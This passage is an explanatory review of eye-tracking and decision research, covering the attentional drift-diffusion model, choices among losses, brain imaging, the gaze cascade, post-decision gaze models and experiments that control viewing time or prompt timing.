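Multiplying a value by θ brings it closer to zero, which makes something a person likes look worse and something they dislike look better. Suppose both options are worth −1 and θ is 0.5. While the person looks left, the drift is d × (−1 + 0.5) = −0.5d, so the evidence moves towards the option on the right. The aDDM therefore predicts that when every option is bad, people will tend to choose the one they have looked at less. The snack experiment could not test this prediction, because Krajbich and colleagues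 had removed every food with a negative rating.

Eum, Gonzalez and Rangel (2026) tested the prediction in two experiments, reported in *Attention and range-normalized sequential integration in aversive value-based choices*. Participants chose between pairs of lotteries, and in some blocks every lottery could only lose them money. One experiment showed the probabilities as coloured dots and the other as numbers. The researchers developed their analysis on part of the data, then repeated it on data they had set aside.

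The reversal did not happen. People were still more likely to choose the lottery they had looked at longer and the one they had looked at last, and neither bias differed detectably in size from the same bias in choices between gains. Eum and colleagues conclude that attention can't simply multiply the raw, signed value of an option.

An additive effect would explain the result, since a fixed boost favors the option being looked at whether it is a gain or a loss. A multiplicative effect could also explain it if people measure value from a reference point other than zero. Eum and colleagues suggest that people compare each option with roughly the worst one available, so a small loss counts as mildly good when the alternative is a large loss.

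Response times can help tell these explanations apart. If gaze only adds a fixed amount, decision speed should not depend on how bad the two losses are overall. Participants decided faster when both losses were milder, which fits the idea that gaze multiplies values measured from a shifted zero. But when the researchers fitted the models to each person's data, the results differed between experiments. In the experiment with dots, models with an additive effect, either alone or combined with a multiplicative one, fitted most people best. In the experiment with numbers, a multiplicative effect alone was usually enough.

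Where zero falls on the rating scale also matters for choices between things people like. The students rated snacks from −10 to 10. If the slider had run from 0 to 20, the same pretzels and chocolate might have scored 14 and 15. The difference would still be one point, so the plain drift-diffusion model would make the same prediction. But with θ at 0.3 and 70% of the gaze on the pretzels, the aDDM's predicted chance of choosing them would rise from 65% to 97%, unless the researchers re-estimated its parameters. To use the aDDM, an assistant would need to know which rating means "worth nothing to me". A reward model doesn't supply this, because it learns only from differences between scores.

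### How large is the gaze discount?

Estimates of θ vary considerably between studies. Krajbich and colleagues got 0.3 from the pooled data, but when they fitted the model to each student separately, the average was 0.52. Eum and colleagues got averages between 0.72 and 0.83.

Part of the disagreement comes from the models used. Eum and colleagues estimated θ with a model that includes both kinds of gaze effect, so θ doesn't have to account for the whole link between looking and choosing. When they removed the additive part, the average θ for gains in the experiment with dots fell from 0.72 to about 0.21. The people and their choices were the same in both cases, so a value of θ estimated with one model can't be applied to another.

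Which estimate is right makes a large practical difference. In the worked example, with θ at 0.3, raising the pretzels' gaze share from 0.5 to 0.7 increased their chance of being chosen by 31 percentage points. With θ at 0.77 and the other settings unchanged, the same increase in gaze share raises that chance by only nine points, from 29% to 38%.

### Differences between people

The discount also varies between people. Krajbich and colleagues' estimates for individual students had a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and four of the 39 students showed no discount. Some of this spread must be measurement error, since each estimate is based on at most 100 choices.

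Thomas, Molter and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze bias differences capture individual choice behaviour*, found a link between gaze and choice in most people, but its strength varied from strong to barely present. Their model, a simpler relative of the aDDM, uses only the share of time spent looking at each option and ignores the order of the looks. They estimated the strength of the link from half of each person's choices and used it to predict the other half accurately (Freie Universität Berlin, *How Looking Affects Consumer Decisions*), so the differences between people were not just noise.

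Thomas and colleagues illustrate the difference with two bottles of juice in a supermarket, where the slightly better one is harder to notice. A shopper with a strong link between gaze and choice will tend to choose the eye-catching bottle, while one with a weak link can look at it just as much and still take the better juice. An assistant watching both shoppers would see the same gaze pattern, but it would mean something different for each shopper.

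If the strength of the link between gaze and choice is a lasting trait, an assistant might be able to measure it once for each user. Smith and Krajbich (2018), in *Attention and Choice Across Domains*, looked for such a trait by giving 44 students up to four kinds of choice: between snacks, between gambles for snacks, between gambles for money, and between ways of splitting money with the next participant. Students whose choices followed their gaze closely in one task tended to show the same pattern in the others.

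The students also took a test of how narrowly they focus their attention, which involved no choices between options. They kept their eyes on the centre of the screen while a small circle flashed to one side to show where to attend. A broken ring then appeared briefly, closer to or further from the cued spot, and they reported whether its gap was at the top or the bottom. Some students did much worse when the ring appeared further from the cued spot. Smith and Krajbich call this "tunnel vision", and students who had more of it also showed a stronger link between gaze and choice. This fits the aDDM well, because someone who takes in little from the edge of their vision should more heavily discount the snack they aren't looking at.

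According to *GLAMbox* (2019), a paper on software for fitting the model that Thomas and colleagues used, Vaidya and Fellows found a stronger link between gaze and choice in patients with damage to the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, in the upper middle part of the front of the brain.

The stable trait could instead be a habit of looking at whatever one has already decided to take, rather than a susceptibility to one's own gaze. People with this habit would show a strong link between gaze and choice in every task, and fitting the aDDM to their choices would give a low θ. The connection with tunnel vision makes this less likely to be the whole explanation but doesn't rule it out.

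### Evidence from brain imaging

If the aDDM is right, some part of the brain should keep a running total that depends on where the person has looked. That part is hard to find because functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen, is too slow to follow a choice that takes two seconds.

Shevlin, Gwinn and colleagues (2026), in *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex*, got around this by slowing the decision down. Twenty people lay in a scanner and chose between two lotteries, each containing three to six snacks they had rated beforehand. They didn't know at first which snacks were in each lottery, but every four to eight seconds they saw one drawn at random from each. They could choose whenever they felt ready, and on average they watched about six draws.

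This let the researchers separate the value of the two snacks on the screen from the total built up over earlier draws. They calculated each quantity with and without weighting the snacks by gaze. In their example, a snack worth 7 appears on the left and one worth 3 on the right. If the person looks left 30% of the time, the weighted difference is 0.3 × 7 − 0.7 × 3 = 0. If they look left 70% of the time, it is 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 3 = 4.

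The clearest result was in the pre-supplementary motor area, a region near the top of the frontal lobes that helps prepare movements. Its activity rose with the accumulated difference in value between the lotteries, and the gaze-weighted total explained activity that the unweighted total did not. The result held when the researchers used each person's own estimated θ (0.77 on average) and when they gave early and late draws different weights.

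Other regions gave less consistent results. The researchers had expected gaze to strengthen the responses of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum, two areas that earlier studies had linked to value, to the snacks currently on the screen. They found no such effect in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and the relationship in the striatum was the opposite of what they expected. Shevlin and colleagues acknowledge that 20 people is a modest sample for an imaging study, although each provided about 380 observations.

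The result does help to show what the pre-supplementary motor area is doing, because its activity depended on the gaze-weighted total. Passing time or a hard choice might have raised the activity, but neither would explain that dependence. People also tended to choose the lottery they had looked at for longer. This remained true when the researchers left out the last draw before each choice, so it can't be explained by a final glance at the chosen side while pressing the button.

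Shevlin and colleagues conclude that the effects of gaze on these signals are part of how people decide, not a by-product. Their evidence is compatible with this but doesn't establish it, because participants looked wherever they wanted. Someone who likes the left-hand snacks more than their ratings suggest may look left more often and build up a stronger leaning towards the left-hand lottery. The ratings don't reflect this leaning, but the gaze-weighted total partly does, because gaze follows it. The gaze-weighted total would then match activity in a decision-tracking region better than the unweighted total does, even if looking had contributed nothing to the decision.

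Brain scans can show the relationship between gaze and a developing decision in more detail than key presses can, but on their own, neither can show which influences the other. To find out whether looking changes the accumulated evidence, researchers have to control where or how long people look, then measure whether their choices change.

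## What makes people look: value, the display and the decision itself

The aDDM calculates how a sequence of looks affects a choice. A researcher supplies the looks, either from a recording or drawn at random, so the model doesn't explain why the wearer of the glasses looked at the pretzels for 1.8 seconds. An assistant needs that explanation, because only some of the possible causes are related to liking pretzels. In the causal diagram, arrows lead into looking from the display, value and the decision.

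### The display

In *The Visual Environment and Attention in Decision Making* (2021), Orquin, Lahm and Stojić combined 122 results from eye-tracking studies of decisions. They expressed each result as a correlation between a factor and how much people looked, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They then repeated the analysis with only the most precise tenth of the results, because small, noisy studies tend to produce exaggerated correlations.

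| Factor linked to more looking | All results | Most precise results |
|---|---|---|
| Central position | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Larger surface | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Fewer competing items | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Standing out visually | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Being preferred | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Relevance to the task instructions | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Being the option eventually chosen | 0.59 | 0.26 |

Across all the results, where people look is linked slightly more strongly to an option's being in the centre than to its being preferred. In the most precise results, the link with central position is about twice as strong as the link with preference. Standing out visually, for example through colour or brightness, matters less than position or size.

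The correlation for the option people eventually choose falls by more than half in the precise results, so the larger figure is probably inflated. Even the smaller figure doesn't establish a cause, because it combines looks that led to the choice with looks that followed it.

These numbers are only a rough guide to any particular shelf. With 122 results spread over at least seven factors, the most precise tenth can include only a couple of results for each factor. The correlations also depend on how much the studies varied each factor. An experiment that doubles the size of a picture will probably find a stronger effect of size than one that enlarges it by a tenth. Still, an assistant that ignored the display would leave out something about as important as preference.

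### Valuable options

Psychologists have traditionally divided attention into two kinds, one driven by what stands out and the other by what a person is trying to do. *Attention biases the process of risky decision‐making*, a review of eye-tracking research, describes a more recent proposal that an object's value can also attract attention.

*Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* (2018) reports evidence for this from choices among three options. The more an option was worth, the more likely people were to look at it first. For two of the three options, this remained true after the researchers accounted for which option the person chose, so an early intention to choose the option can't fully explain it. The result contradicts a common assumption in work on the aDDM that the first look doesn't depend on value.

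Value can affect the first look only if people can recognise something about an option's worth from the corner of their eye, which is probably easier with some displays than others. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' comparisons of AI-generated images, the first look didn't predict the choice. The eyes and covert attention, which moves without the eyes, can also respond differently to the same thing. *Attractive faces draw our gaze but fail to hijack our peripheral attention* (Petrova, 2026) reports on an experiment in which attractive faces drew people's eyes but had no effect on their covert attention.

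Value can also affect how long a look lasts. In *Monkeys exhibit human-like gaze biases in economic decisions*, monkeys chose between targets worth different amounts of juice. Their first look lasted about 3 milliseconds longer for each extra drop that the target offered. Looks in the middle of a trial were about 35 milliseconds shorter for each extra drop that the other target offered. If people behave similarly, they look longer at the snack they choose partly because they like it more.

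### Useful information

Value might attract gaze for a more practical reason. Looking at a snack helps a person work out how much they would enjoy it, but looking takes time, so a sensible person would look where the information is most useful. Models of optimal sampling calculate where a person should look on this basis.

In these models, a person has an uncertain estimate of each option's value, and looking at an option makes its estimate more precise. At each moment, the person can choose, keep looking at the same option or switch to another. The best action depends on whether looking longer is expected to improve the choice enough to justify the time. Other things being equal, people should look at options they're still unsure about.

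They should also concentrate on the options that might win. Suppose the shelf also holds rice cakes, which the wearer can rule out with a quick look. Learning more about them won't change the choice, so the wearer should look back and forth between the pretzels and the chocolate. In *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, Callaway and colleagues show that the optimal policy directs gaze to the two options with the highest estimated values. With three snacks on the screen, the higher-rated ones were looked at for longer, both in their simulations and by real people.

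With only two snacks, both are contenders, so the policy should not direct more attention to the better one. The simulations still showed slightly more looking at the better snack, which Callaway and colleagues attribute to the tendency to look last at the chosen item. If this account is right, gaze would give an assistant better evidence of which snacks the wearer is seriously considering than of which of the final two they prefer.

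To explain why people choose what they have looked at for longer, the models must also assume that people's initial estimates are too low. Looking at an option then tends to raise its estimate towards the truth. Ting and Gluth discuss this assumption in *Unraveling information processes of decision-making with eye-tracking data* (2024), a review that covers both the model by Callaway and colleagues and a similar one that Jang and colleagues published in 2021.

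For example, suppose the pretzels and the chocolate are both worth 5 to the wearer, who starts by guessing 0 for each. Each look gives a noisy reading of the snack's value, and the starting guess counts as much as two readings. After one reading of the chocolate, its estimated value will average 5/3, or about 1.7. After four readings of the pretzels, their estimated value will average 20/6, or about 3.3. The wearer will tend to choose the pretzels because they looked at the pretzels more. If the starting guess had been 5, both estimates would have averaged 5, and the extra looks would have given the pretzels no advantage.

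Ting and Gluth question whether people systematically underestimate options in this way. Students in the original snack experiment might have done so, because Krajbich and colleagues removed every food with a negative rating without telling them. A student who expected the full range of foods would have started with estimates that were too low. But the students made 100 choices, so they had plenty of time to notice that they weren't being shown any foods they disliked.

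### The gaze cascade

The best-known evidence that gaze follows a developing decision comes from *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference* (2003), by Shinsuke Shimojo and colleagues. They showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. People divided their gaze evenly at first, then looked more and more at the face they would choose, a shift the researchers named the gaze cascade. The cascade also appeared when people compared the attractiveness of unfamiliar abstract shapes, but it was much weaker when they judged the shape of the faces.

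Shimojo and colleagues proposed that people look more at what they like and that looking at something makes them like it more, so one option's small initial lead grows until the person chooses it. They supported the claim that looking increases liking with experiments that controlled how long people looked at each face.

In 2020, Gluth and colleagues added a similar loop to the aDDM. Their review gives the rule, which for two options becomes:

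P(look left) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ(evidence for left − evidence for right))

The parameter γ sets how strongly the evidence so far draws the person's eyes to the option that is ahead. If γ is 0, the person is equally likely to look at either option. If γ is 2 and the pretzels are ahead by 0.5, the person looks at the pretzels next 73% of the time. In the aDDM, evidence also builds up faster for whatever the person is looking at, so the pretzels' lead tends to grow.

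But in *Implications of Visual Attention Phenomena for Models of Preferential Choice*, Mullett and Stewart (2016) used simulations to show that a cascade can appear without any such loop. In their simplest successful version, each look goes to one of two items at random and adds one point to that item's score. The decision ends when one item leads by four points, which takes about 16 looks on average. The scores don't affect where the simulated person looks.

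Even so, the last two looks always go to the winner, because an item can only win by moving from a lead of three to a lead of four, and it can only reach a lead of three from a lead of two. Each of the two looks before those goes to the winner 75% of the time, and the one before that about 64% of the time. Far enough from the end, the figure is close to 50%. Lining up many such decisions by their endings therefore produces a cascade, even though the looks were random when they happened.

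The cascade depends on the stopping rule. It disappeared when Mullett and Stewart ended the decision as soon as either item reached a fixed total. Instead, gaze favoured the winner by a steady amount for most of the trial and then jumped at the last look. Under a fixed total, it doesn't matter when the winner collected its points, but a rule that requires a lead of four points usually needs a run of looks at the winner near the end. Adding a feedback loop to the fixed-total version made its predictions worse.

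Mitsuda and Glaholt (2014), in *Gaze bias during visual preference judgments*, tested the loop more directly. Earlier work had suggested that people tend to prefer faces they have seen before but scenes they have not. If so, looking at a scene should make it less appealing, which should weaken the loop and make the cascade smaller for scenes than for faces. When 48 students chose between pairs of faces and pairs of scenes, the overall bias towards the chosen picture was about the same for both, and the tendency to look last at the chosen picture was slightly stronger for scenes.

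So the cascade may not require people to be drawn to the option they are starting to prefer. In Mullett and Stewart's simulations, looking still influences the decision, since each look adds a point, but the 2026 reanalysis of the snack experiments shows that the cascade can also appear when looking has no influence.

### Two predictions of the aDDM

In *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, Ariel Zylberberg, Ian Krajbich and Michael Shadlen tested two predictions that follow from the aDDM's central idea, that looking multiplies value. The first dataset the three reanalysed came from the study in which Krajbich, Armel and Rangel had introduced the model 16 years earlier.

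If looking multiplies value, the tendency to choose the snack seen last should be stronger when both snacks are worth a lot, because there is more value to multiply. The researchers sorted trials into five groups by the combined rating of the two snacks. Within each group, they estimated how well the last look predicted the choice after accounting for the difference in ratings. In all four datasets where they could do this, the link either weakened as the combined rating rose or showed no reliable change.

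The other prediction is that the chosen snack will have a larger average share of gaze when the choice goes against the ratings. Say the pretzels are worth 1 to the wearer and the chocolate 5, with θ at 0.3. Under the averaged formula in the previous section, the wearer takes the pretzels 3% of the time when the pretzels get 30% of the gaze and 15% of the time when they get 70%. If these two patterns of gaze are equally common, the wearer will have looked mostly at the pretzels in about five in six of the choices where they take them, so the pretzels' average gaze share in those choices will be 0.63. When the wearer takes the chocolate, its average share will be only 0.51, because they usually take it wherever they look.

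The aDDM therefore predicts that the chosen snack will have a larger advantage in looking time when the person picks the lower-rated snack, and that this advantage will grow with response time. When the person picks the higher-rated snack, the advantage should shrink with response time and even reverse on slow trials, because a person who decides surprisingly slowly probably spent much of that time looking at the worse snack.

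Zylberberg and colleagues tested this in seven datasets from six studies of 28 to 44 people each. The chosen snack's advantage did not differ significantly between the two kinds of choice in any dataset.

This test depends on the ratings being accurate, though. People can choose against their ratings and still get what they wanted, and if this happened often enough, the difference that the aDDM predicts would be harder to detect. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and they also tried a version of the aDDM in which each snack's value could differ from its rating, but it did no better.

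Ting and Gluth independently tested the prediction about the last look in *High overall values mitigate gaze-related effects in perceptual and preferential choices* (2025), having presented the experiment at a conference in 2023. Sixty people chose between snacks and also made judgements about what they saw, at three levels of overall value or intensity. As overall value rose, the last-fixation bias weakened in the snack choices but not in the perceptual judgements.

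### A model in which gaze follows the decision

Zylberberg and colleagues propose an alternative in which evidence builds up as in the standard drift-diffusion model, regardless of where the person looks. Once the evidence reaches a threshold, the person usually looks at the chosen snack before pressing the key, and keeps looking at it.

Suppose that after the decision, the eyes take 0.35 seconds to reach the chosen snack and the hand takes 0.65 seconds to press the key. The person then spends the last 0.3 seconds looking at the chosen snack. If they divided their gaze evenly before that, the chosen snack gets 0.3 seconds more viewing time than the other. The model succeeds where the aDDM fails because this advantage is the same whether the person picked the higher-rated snack or the lower-rated one, and whether they love both snacks or barely like them.

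The model also explains why the cascade looks gradual. The eyes jump to the chosen snack at a different time before the key press on each trial, so averaging many trials produces a smooth curve. On some trials, people press the key before their eyes jump, which is why they sometimes choose one snack while looking at the other.

If the eyes follow a decision that has already been made, they should keep moving to the chosen snack after the key press, because on some trials they won't have reached it yet. The researchers found that most people were more likely to be looking at the chosen snack in the 200 milliseconds after the press than in the 200 milliseconds before it. This later looking can't have caused the choice. Someone who thinks gaze matters only while people are deciding would need a separate explanation for the continued shift.

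People have good reasons to look at what they have chosen. In everyday life, they usually reach for it next, which is easier while looking at it. They might also anticipate how it will taste or check that they are happy with the decision. The experiment may have added another reason, because the rejected snack usually disappears from the screen as soon as the person responds. The researchers suggest removing the chosen snack instead, to see whether people still look at it.

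Some older evidence suggests that the cascade isn't just a side effect of responding. Mullett and Stewart point out that it still occurs when people have to look away from the pictures to respond, and even after the screen goes blank. This rules out the idea that people look left just to help them press the left key. It's weaker evidence against the idea that they have already decided, since someone could settle on a picture, linger on it and then look away to respond.

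### What the post-decision model misses

The model fits the students' choices and response times well but underestimates the link between looking time and choice. As the difference in looking time between the two snacks grows, the probability of choosing the one viewed longer rises more steeply among the students than in the simulations. People may therefore look longer at the snack they will choose even before they have decided.

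Data on the first look support the same conclusion. In the model, a longer first look at a snack predicts choosing it only when the person decides during that look, without going on to look at the other snack. But students who looked at the snacks two or three times in total were more likely to choose the first one they looked at if that first look was longer. With four or five looks, there was no reliable link.

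The evidence for this is moderate. The researchers ran four tests, one for each number of looks, and the two positive results had p-values of 0.013 and 0.026. Neither would quite remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. It would also be unsurprising if the link faded in longer trials, because later looks have more time to dilute the effect of the first.

Looking may influence the decision early on, or the student may like the snack more than its rating suggests. The post-decision simulations leave out both possibilities, because they draw the length of each look at random, regardless of value. Letting value affect looking in the simulations might narrow the gap, even if looking still had no influence on choice.

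Another weakness is that the model must assume evidence is noisier for more valuable snacks to explain why people choose between them faster. Neuroscience offers some support for this, since brain cells tend to fire more for better options, and their firing usually varies more at higher rates. But more noise should also make people less accurate. In *Explicit value cues and response caution in value-based decisions*, a study of choices between snacks, abstract art and trained stimuli, accuracy rose with overall value in most cases. In Gluth and Ting's snack task, however, accuracy was lowest at the middle level of value.

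Their last-fixation result is hard to reconcile with either the aDDM or the post-decision model, because the post-decision model predicts that the bias stays the same whatever the overall value. If the bias really shrinks, both models are missing something.

### Combining the explanations

Looking may influence the decision at first and then follow it. According to Ting and Gluth's review, Westbrook and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2020, in which gaze multiplies value early in a choice and has an additive effect later. The later effect could reflect a decision the person has already made.

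Zylberberg and colleagues built a combined model that runs the aDDM up to the threshold and then moves the gaze to the chosen snack. It described the last look better than the aDDM alone. But it still wrongly predicted a larger looking advantage for choices that go against the ratings, and too weak a link between the first look and the choice. Letting the strength of the evidence vary randomly from trial to trial didn't fix either problem. An additive version of the aDDM also got the looking advantage wrong.

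The optimal sampling models didn't do any better. Callaway and colleagues' model fails both tests for much the same reasons as the aDDM. Jang and colleagues' model wrongly predicts that people who take about 1.5 seconds to choose will tend to pick the snack they have looked at less.

One newer model might do better. In the reviews that eLife published with *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, a reviewer from Gluth's group reported that their own theory of how people search for information correctly predicts the same looking advantage for both kinds of choice, but wrongly predicts a slight increase in the last-fixation bias. Zylberberg and colleagues tried a variant and found that it got the looking advantage wrong, as the aDDM does. They thought a more realistic treatment of how long looks last might help, and left the question for another study.

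Another reviewer objected to the post-decision model's timing. The model assumes that the eyes take about 0.35 seconds on average to move to the chosen snack after the decision. In monkeys trained to report simple judgements with their eyes, the delay is closer to 0.1 seconds. The estimated delays for the hand were also about twice as long as a button press normally takes. The reviewer suspected that people are still deciding during some of this time, perhaps about which action to take. The reviewer also doubted that a single threshold could trigger both eye and hand movements, since different brain areas plan them.

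Zylberberg and colleagues replied that these numbers are not meant as physical minimums for moving an eye or a finger. Some students took about the same time over easy and hard choices, perhaps because they were bored or distracted, and the model can fit them only with a long delay outside the decision. When the researchers reran the simulations with a range of eye delays, the size of the effects changed, but the cascade remained, and the looking advantage stayed the same for both kinds of choice.

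This shows that the results don't depend on one convenient number, but it doesn't show that people have finished deciding before the delay begins. If they are still weighing the snacks during part of that third of a second, some of the gaze that the model treats as following the decision could be contributing to it. The researchers also chose the eye delay to make the simulated effects about the right size, so the size of the cascade is not independent evidence for the model.

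### Choosing what to reject

In an ordinary choice, the snack a person wants is also the one they are about to select. Asking people to pick the snack they don't want separates the two.

In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose the snack they preferred in some blocks of trials and the one they liked less in others. People looked longer at the better snack when choosing the one they preferred, and at the worse snack when choosing the one they liked less. Similarly, when shown circles of dots, they looked longer at the circle with more dots when asked which had more, and at the circle with fewer when asked which had fewer.

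The reversal suggests that looking doesn't simply make things more appealing, and that people don't simply look at what they like. Sepulveda and colleagues conclude that people use gaze to gather the evidence the task calls for, and they explain the results with a version of the aDDM in which looking amplifies that evidence instead of value. Zylberberg and colleagues have a simpler explanation, that people look at the option they select at the end of the decision, whether they mean to eat it or reject it.

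The timing of the looks can help separate these explanations. Mitsuda and Glaholt asked their students to select the picture they liked more in some blocks and the one they disliked more in others. In both cases, they tended to look last at the picture they selected. But the look before that was longer for the selected picture only when they were choosing what they liked. When they were choosing what they disliked, the only detectable bias was in the last look.

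The dislike choices fit the post-decision model. The like choices suggest that something else happens earlier, perhaps that people linger on a picture they find attractive. But in that case, people choosing what they disliked should have lingered on the picture they didn't choose before the last look, and they didn't. The dislike choices were also slower overall, and Mitsuda and Glaholt suggest that people may have less practice at picking what they dislike, so they take longer to tell the pictures apart.

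With more options, the goal affects gaze well before the final moment. Frömer, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Goals shape dynamics of attention and selection for value-based decision-making*, showed 44 people sets of four products. In separate blocks, people chose the best product, chose the worst, rated how much they liked the whole set or rated how much they disliked it. More valuable products got a larger share of gaze when people were choosing the best, and less valuable products did when they were choosing the worst.

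The difference between the best and worst products appeared about 1.4 seconds before the response. People probably take much less time than that to press a key after deciding, so the post-decision model probably can't explain the whole difference. People seem to have begun narrowing the options even earlier, before they had looked at all four products. Their first four looks covered all four in about three-quarters of trials, but this was less likely when they were trying to find the best one and the products were good.

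When people rated the whole set, a product's value had no detectable effect on how much they looked at it. They still liked some products more than others, but they had no reason to concentrate on any one. An assistant that watches someone look along a shelf may therefore learn little about their preferences if they are only browsing. If they are deciding which snack to put back, it could wrongly infer that they prefer the one they like least.

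## Experiments that control where or when people look

An experimenter can remove some of the influences on where people look by randomizing how long each option appears. If a computer picks pretzels at random to stay on the screen longer than chocolate, wanting pretzels can't explain the extra time. If people then choose the pretzels more often, the longer look must have helped in some way.

Most experiments of this kind control how long people see each option, or which of its features they see. Others let people look wherever they like and control only when they have to answer. The two approaches have produced effects of similar size, but they don't support the same conclusion.

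### Showing one option for longer

To test their idea that looking at a face makes people like it more, Shimojo and colleagues controlled how long each face was shown. Two faces appeared in turn on opposite sides of a screen, one for 900 milliseconds and the other for 300. According to a Caltech announcement (2003), the longer-shown face had no advantage after two rounds, but people chose it about 59% of the time after twelve. When the faces appeared in turn in the centre of the screen, so that nobody had to move their eyes, the extra time made no difference. The researchers concluded that shifting gaze mattered, not just exposure.

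Later work contradicts that conclusion. Pleskac, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option’s Value*, cite two studies that found an effect of exposure without eye movements, and also found one themselves. They had 63 students watch two "ponds", patches of red or blue dots that stood for fish. The number of dots changed 20 times a second. The ponds appeared alternately in the centre of the screen, and the first was visible for between 33% and 75% of the time. Half the students chose which pond to fish from and earned points for their catch. The other half only judged which pond had more fish on average.

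Both groups favoured the pond they had seen for longer. Raising a pond's share of the viewing time from 33% to 75% had the same effect as adding about 39 fish for the students who were choosing, and 33 for those who were judging. The ponds held an average of 105 to 155 fish. Pleskac and colleagues emphasise the gap between the groups, which they take as evidence that attention raises an option's value as well as affecting how people perceive it. But the effect was about five-sixths as large among students who weren't choosing what they wanted. The researchers also acknowledge that the two groups received different feedback and rewards, which could explain the gap.

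In another of their experiments, 61 people looked freely at two ponds side by side. Just before the ponds appeared, a red dot flashed for 67 milliseconds on the left, on the right or in the centre. Participants knew that the dot carried no information, but they still tended to look first at the side where it flashed, and they spent longer looking there. Moving the flash from one side to the other shifted choices by the equivalent of 11 fish and judgements by 8. Some of the effect on choices may not have come from looking at the ponds, though, because in the model the researchers fitted, the flash also biased choices towards its side before any evidence had come in.

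### When a longer look hurts

In a 2008 experiment discussed in *Considering What We Know and What We Don’t Know* (Frömer, Callaway and colleagues, 2025), Armel and colleagues controlled how long people saw each option. Longer exposure made people more likely to choose things they liked and less likely to choose things they disliked, as the aDDM predicts.

Frömer and colleagues found a similar reversal with everyday products that weren't unpleasant. In two experiments with 30 and 31 people, pictures of two products alternated on the screen until the person chose or five seconds had passed. One product appeared for about 500 milliseconds at a time and the other for about 200, regardless of how much the person liked them. People tended to choose the product they saw for longer when they had rated both highly, and the one they saw for less time when they had rated both poorly. Across all pairs,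 longer exposure gave no reliable advantage.

The researchers attribute this to people's uncertainty about the product they have seen less. Their model resembles the optimal sampling models, except that people's starting guess is roughly the products' average value instead of being too low. Suppose the average product is worth 5 to a shopper, so they start by guessing 5 for every product, and this guess counts as much as two noisy readings. If two products are both really worth 8, one reading brings the estimate to 6 on average, and four readings bring it to 7, so the shopper will tend to take the product they have looked at more. If both are really worth 2, one reading brings the estimate down to 4 and four bring it down to 3, so the shopper will tend to take the product they have looked at less.

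A further result supports this account. In the second experiment, people also reported how sure they were of each rating. Being surer of a product's value, like seeing it for longer, made people more likely to choose good products and less likely to choose poor ones. The aDDM has no obvious way to explain this, since it doesn't represent how sure people are.

The reversal is hard to reconcile with the experiments on losses by Eum and colleagues, in which people still favoured the lottery they had looked at longer. One difference is that those participants chose where to look and for how long. Frömer and colleagues suggest that people who look freely may look more at the option they already think is best, which would link looking with choosing even when all the options are bad. Consistent with this, Pleskac and colleagues fitted models and found an additive effect of gaze when people looked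 freely, but not when the researchers set the viewing times. So part of the additive effect in earlier studies may have arisen because people looked more at options they already preferred.

### Directing attention to features

Options usually have several features, and people can look at one feature while ignoring another. In *A multiattribute attentional drift diffusion model*, Fisher (2021) asked 33 people to choose between pairs of food bundles. Each bundle contained one food the person liked and one they disliked, such as chocolate with green beans. The four foods appeared one at a time. One stayed on the screen until an eye tracker showed that the person had looked at it for 500 to 850 milliseconds, and the others disappeared after 200 to 260. The person then chose a bundle. Everyone faced the same 50 choices four times, with a different food shown for longer each time.

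People chose the left-hand bundle 2.3 percentage points more often when the long look went to one of its foods than when it went to a food on the right. The effect was small but unlikely to be due to chance. It also held for disliked foods. A longer look at the green beans made people slightly more likely to choose the bundle containing them, which is the opposite of what Armel's experiment would suggest. Fisher thinks the relationship may differ when each option combines good and bad features, but the experiment doesn't explain why.

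*Intertemporal Choices Are Causally Influenced by Fluctuations in Visual Attention* (Fisher, 2021) reports experiments on choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. In one of Fisher's examples, a shopper can buy an outfit today or wait a month for the sale. Thinking about the price favours waiting, while thinking about when they could wear the outfit favours buying it now. Directing people's attention to features that favoured waiting increased the number of patient choices by 5% to 11%. These are relative increases, so someone who would otherwise have waited in 50 cases out of 100 would wait in about 53 to 55. The effect was larger among people who were closer to indifferent.

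These experiments suggest that a display could favour an option without making people look at it more. For example, a shop could print the discount in large type and the delivery date in small type. Total dwell time on each product might not reveal this influence. Two studies in *Exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze to bias intertemporal choice* fit this idea. A procedure linked to people's gaze biased their choices when it targeted an attribute, but not when it targeted one of the two options. Each study had only 45 participants, so the second could easily have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

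### Choosing when to ask

With a gaze-contingent prompt, a computer tells people to answer once their gaze has met a preset condition. *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze* (Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) introduced a version that several later studies copied. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and then saw two possible answers, "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". The computer had secretly picked one at random as the target. Once the participant had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds in total and at the other answer for at least 250, both answers disappeared and the participant had to choose. If this hadn't happened within three seconds, the prompt came anyway.

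Twenty people chose the target in 58.2% of trials. In a follow-up, 21 people who could answer early chose the target in 55.4% of the trials in which they waited for the prompt. When interviewed after the first of these experiments, no one reported noticing that the prompts depended on where they were looking. Pärnamets and colleagues concluded that gaze "not only reflects a developing moral decision but also influences it".

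### The missing trials

The 58.2% figure excludes the trials in which the three seconds ran out. Excluding them can create an effect where none exists, even though the computer never applied its rule in those trials.

Suppose someone firmly believes that murder is never justifiable. They look at that answer for two and a half seconds and at the other answer for half a second, and nothing about the prompt could change their mind. If the target is "never justifiable", their gaze triggers the prompt and they choose the target. If the target is "sometimes justifiable", they look at it for less than 750 milliseconds, so the trial times out and they choose "never justifiable". Over many such trials, they choose the target half the time. But if the researchers keep only the triggered trials, the person will have chosen the target every time.

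Newell and Le Pelley made this criticism in 2018. When they repeated the experiment and included every trial, they found no effect on moral choices, but they did find one on certain perceptual judgements. Falandays and colleagues report that restoring the missing 16% of trials in the original experiment reduces the figure from 58% to 54%, which is still significantly above chance.

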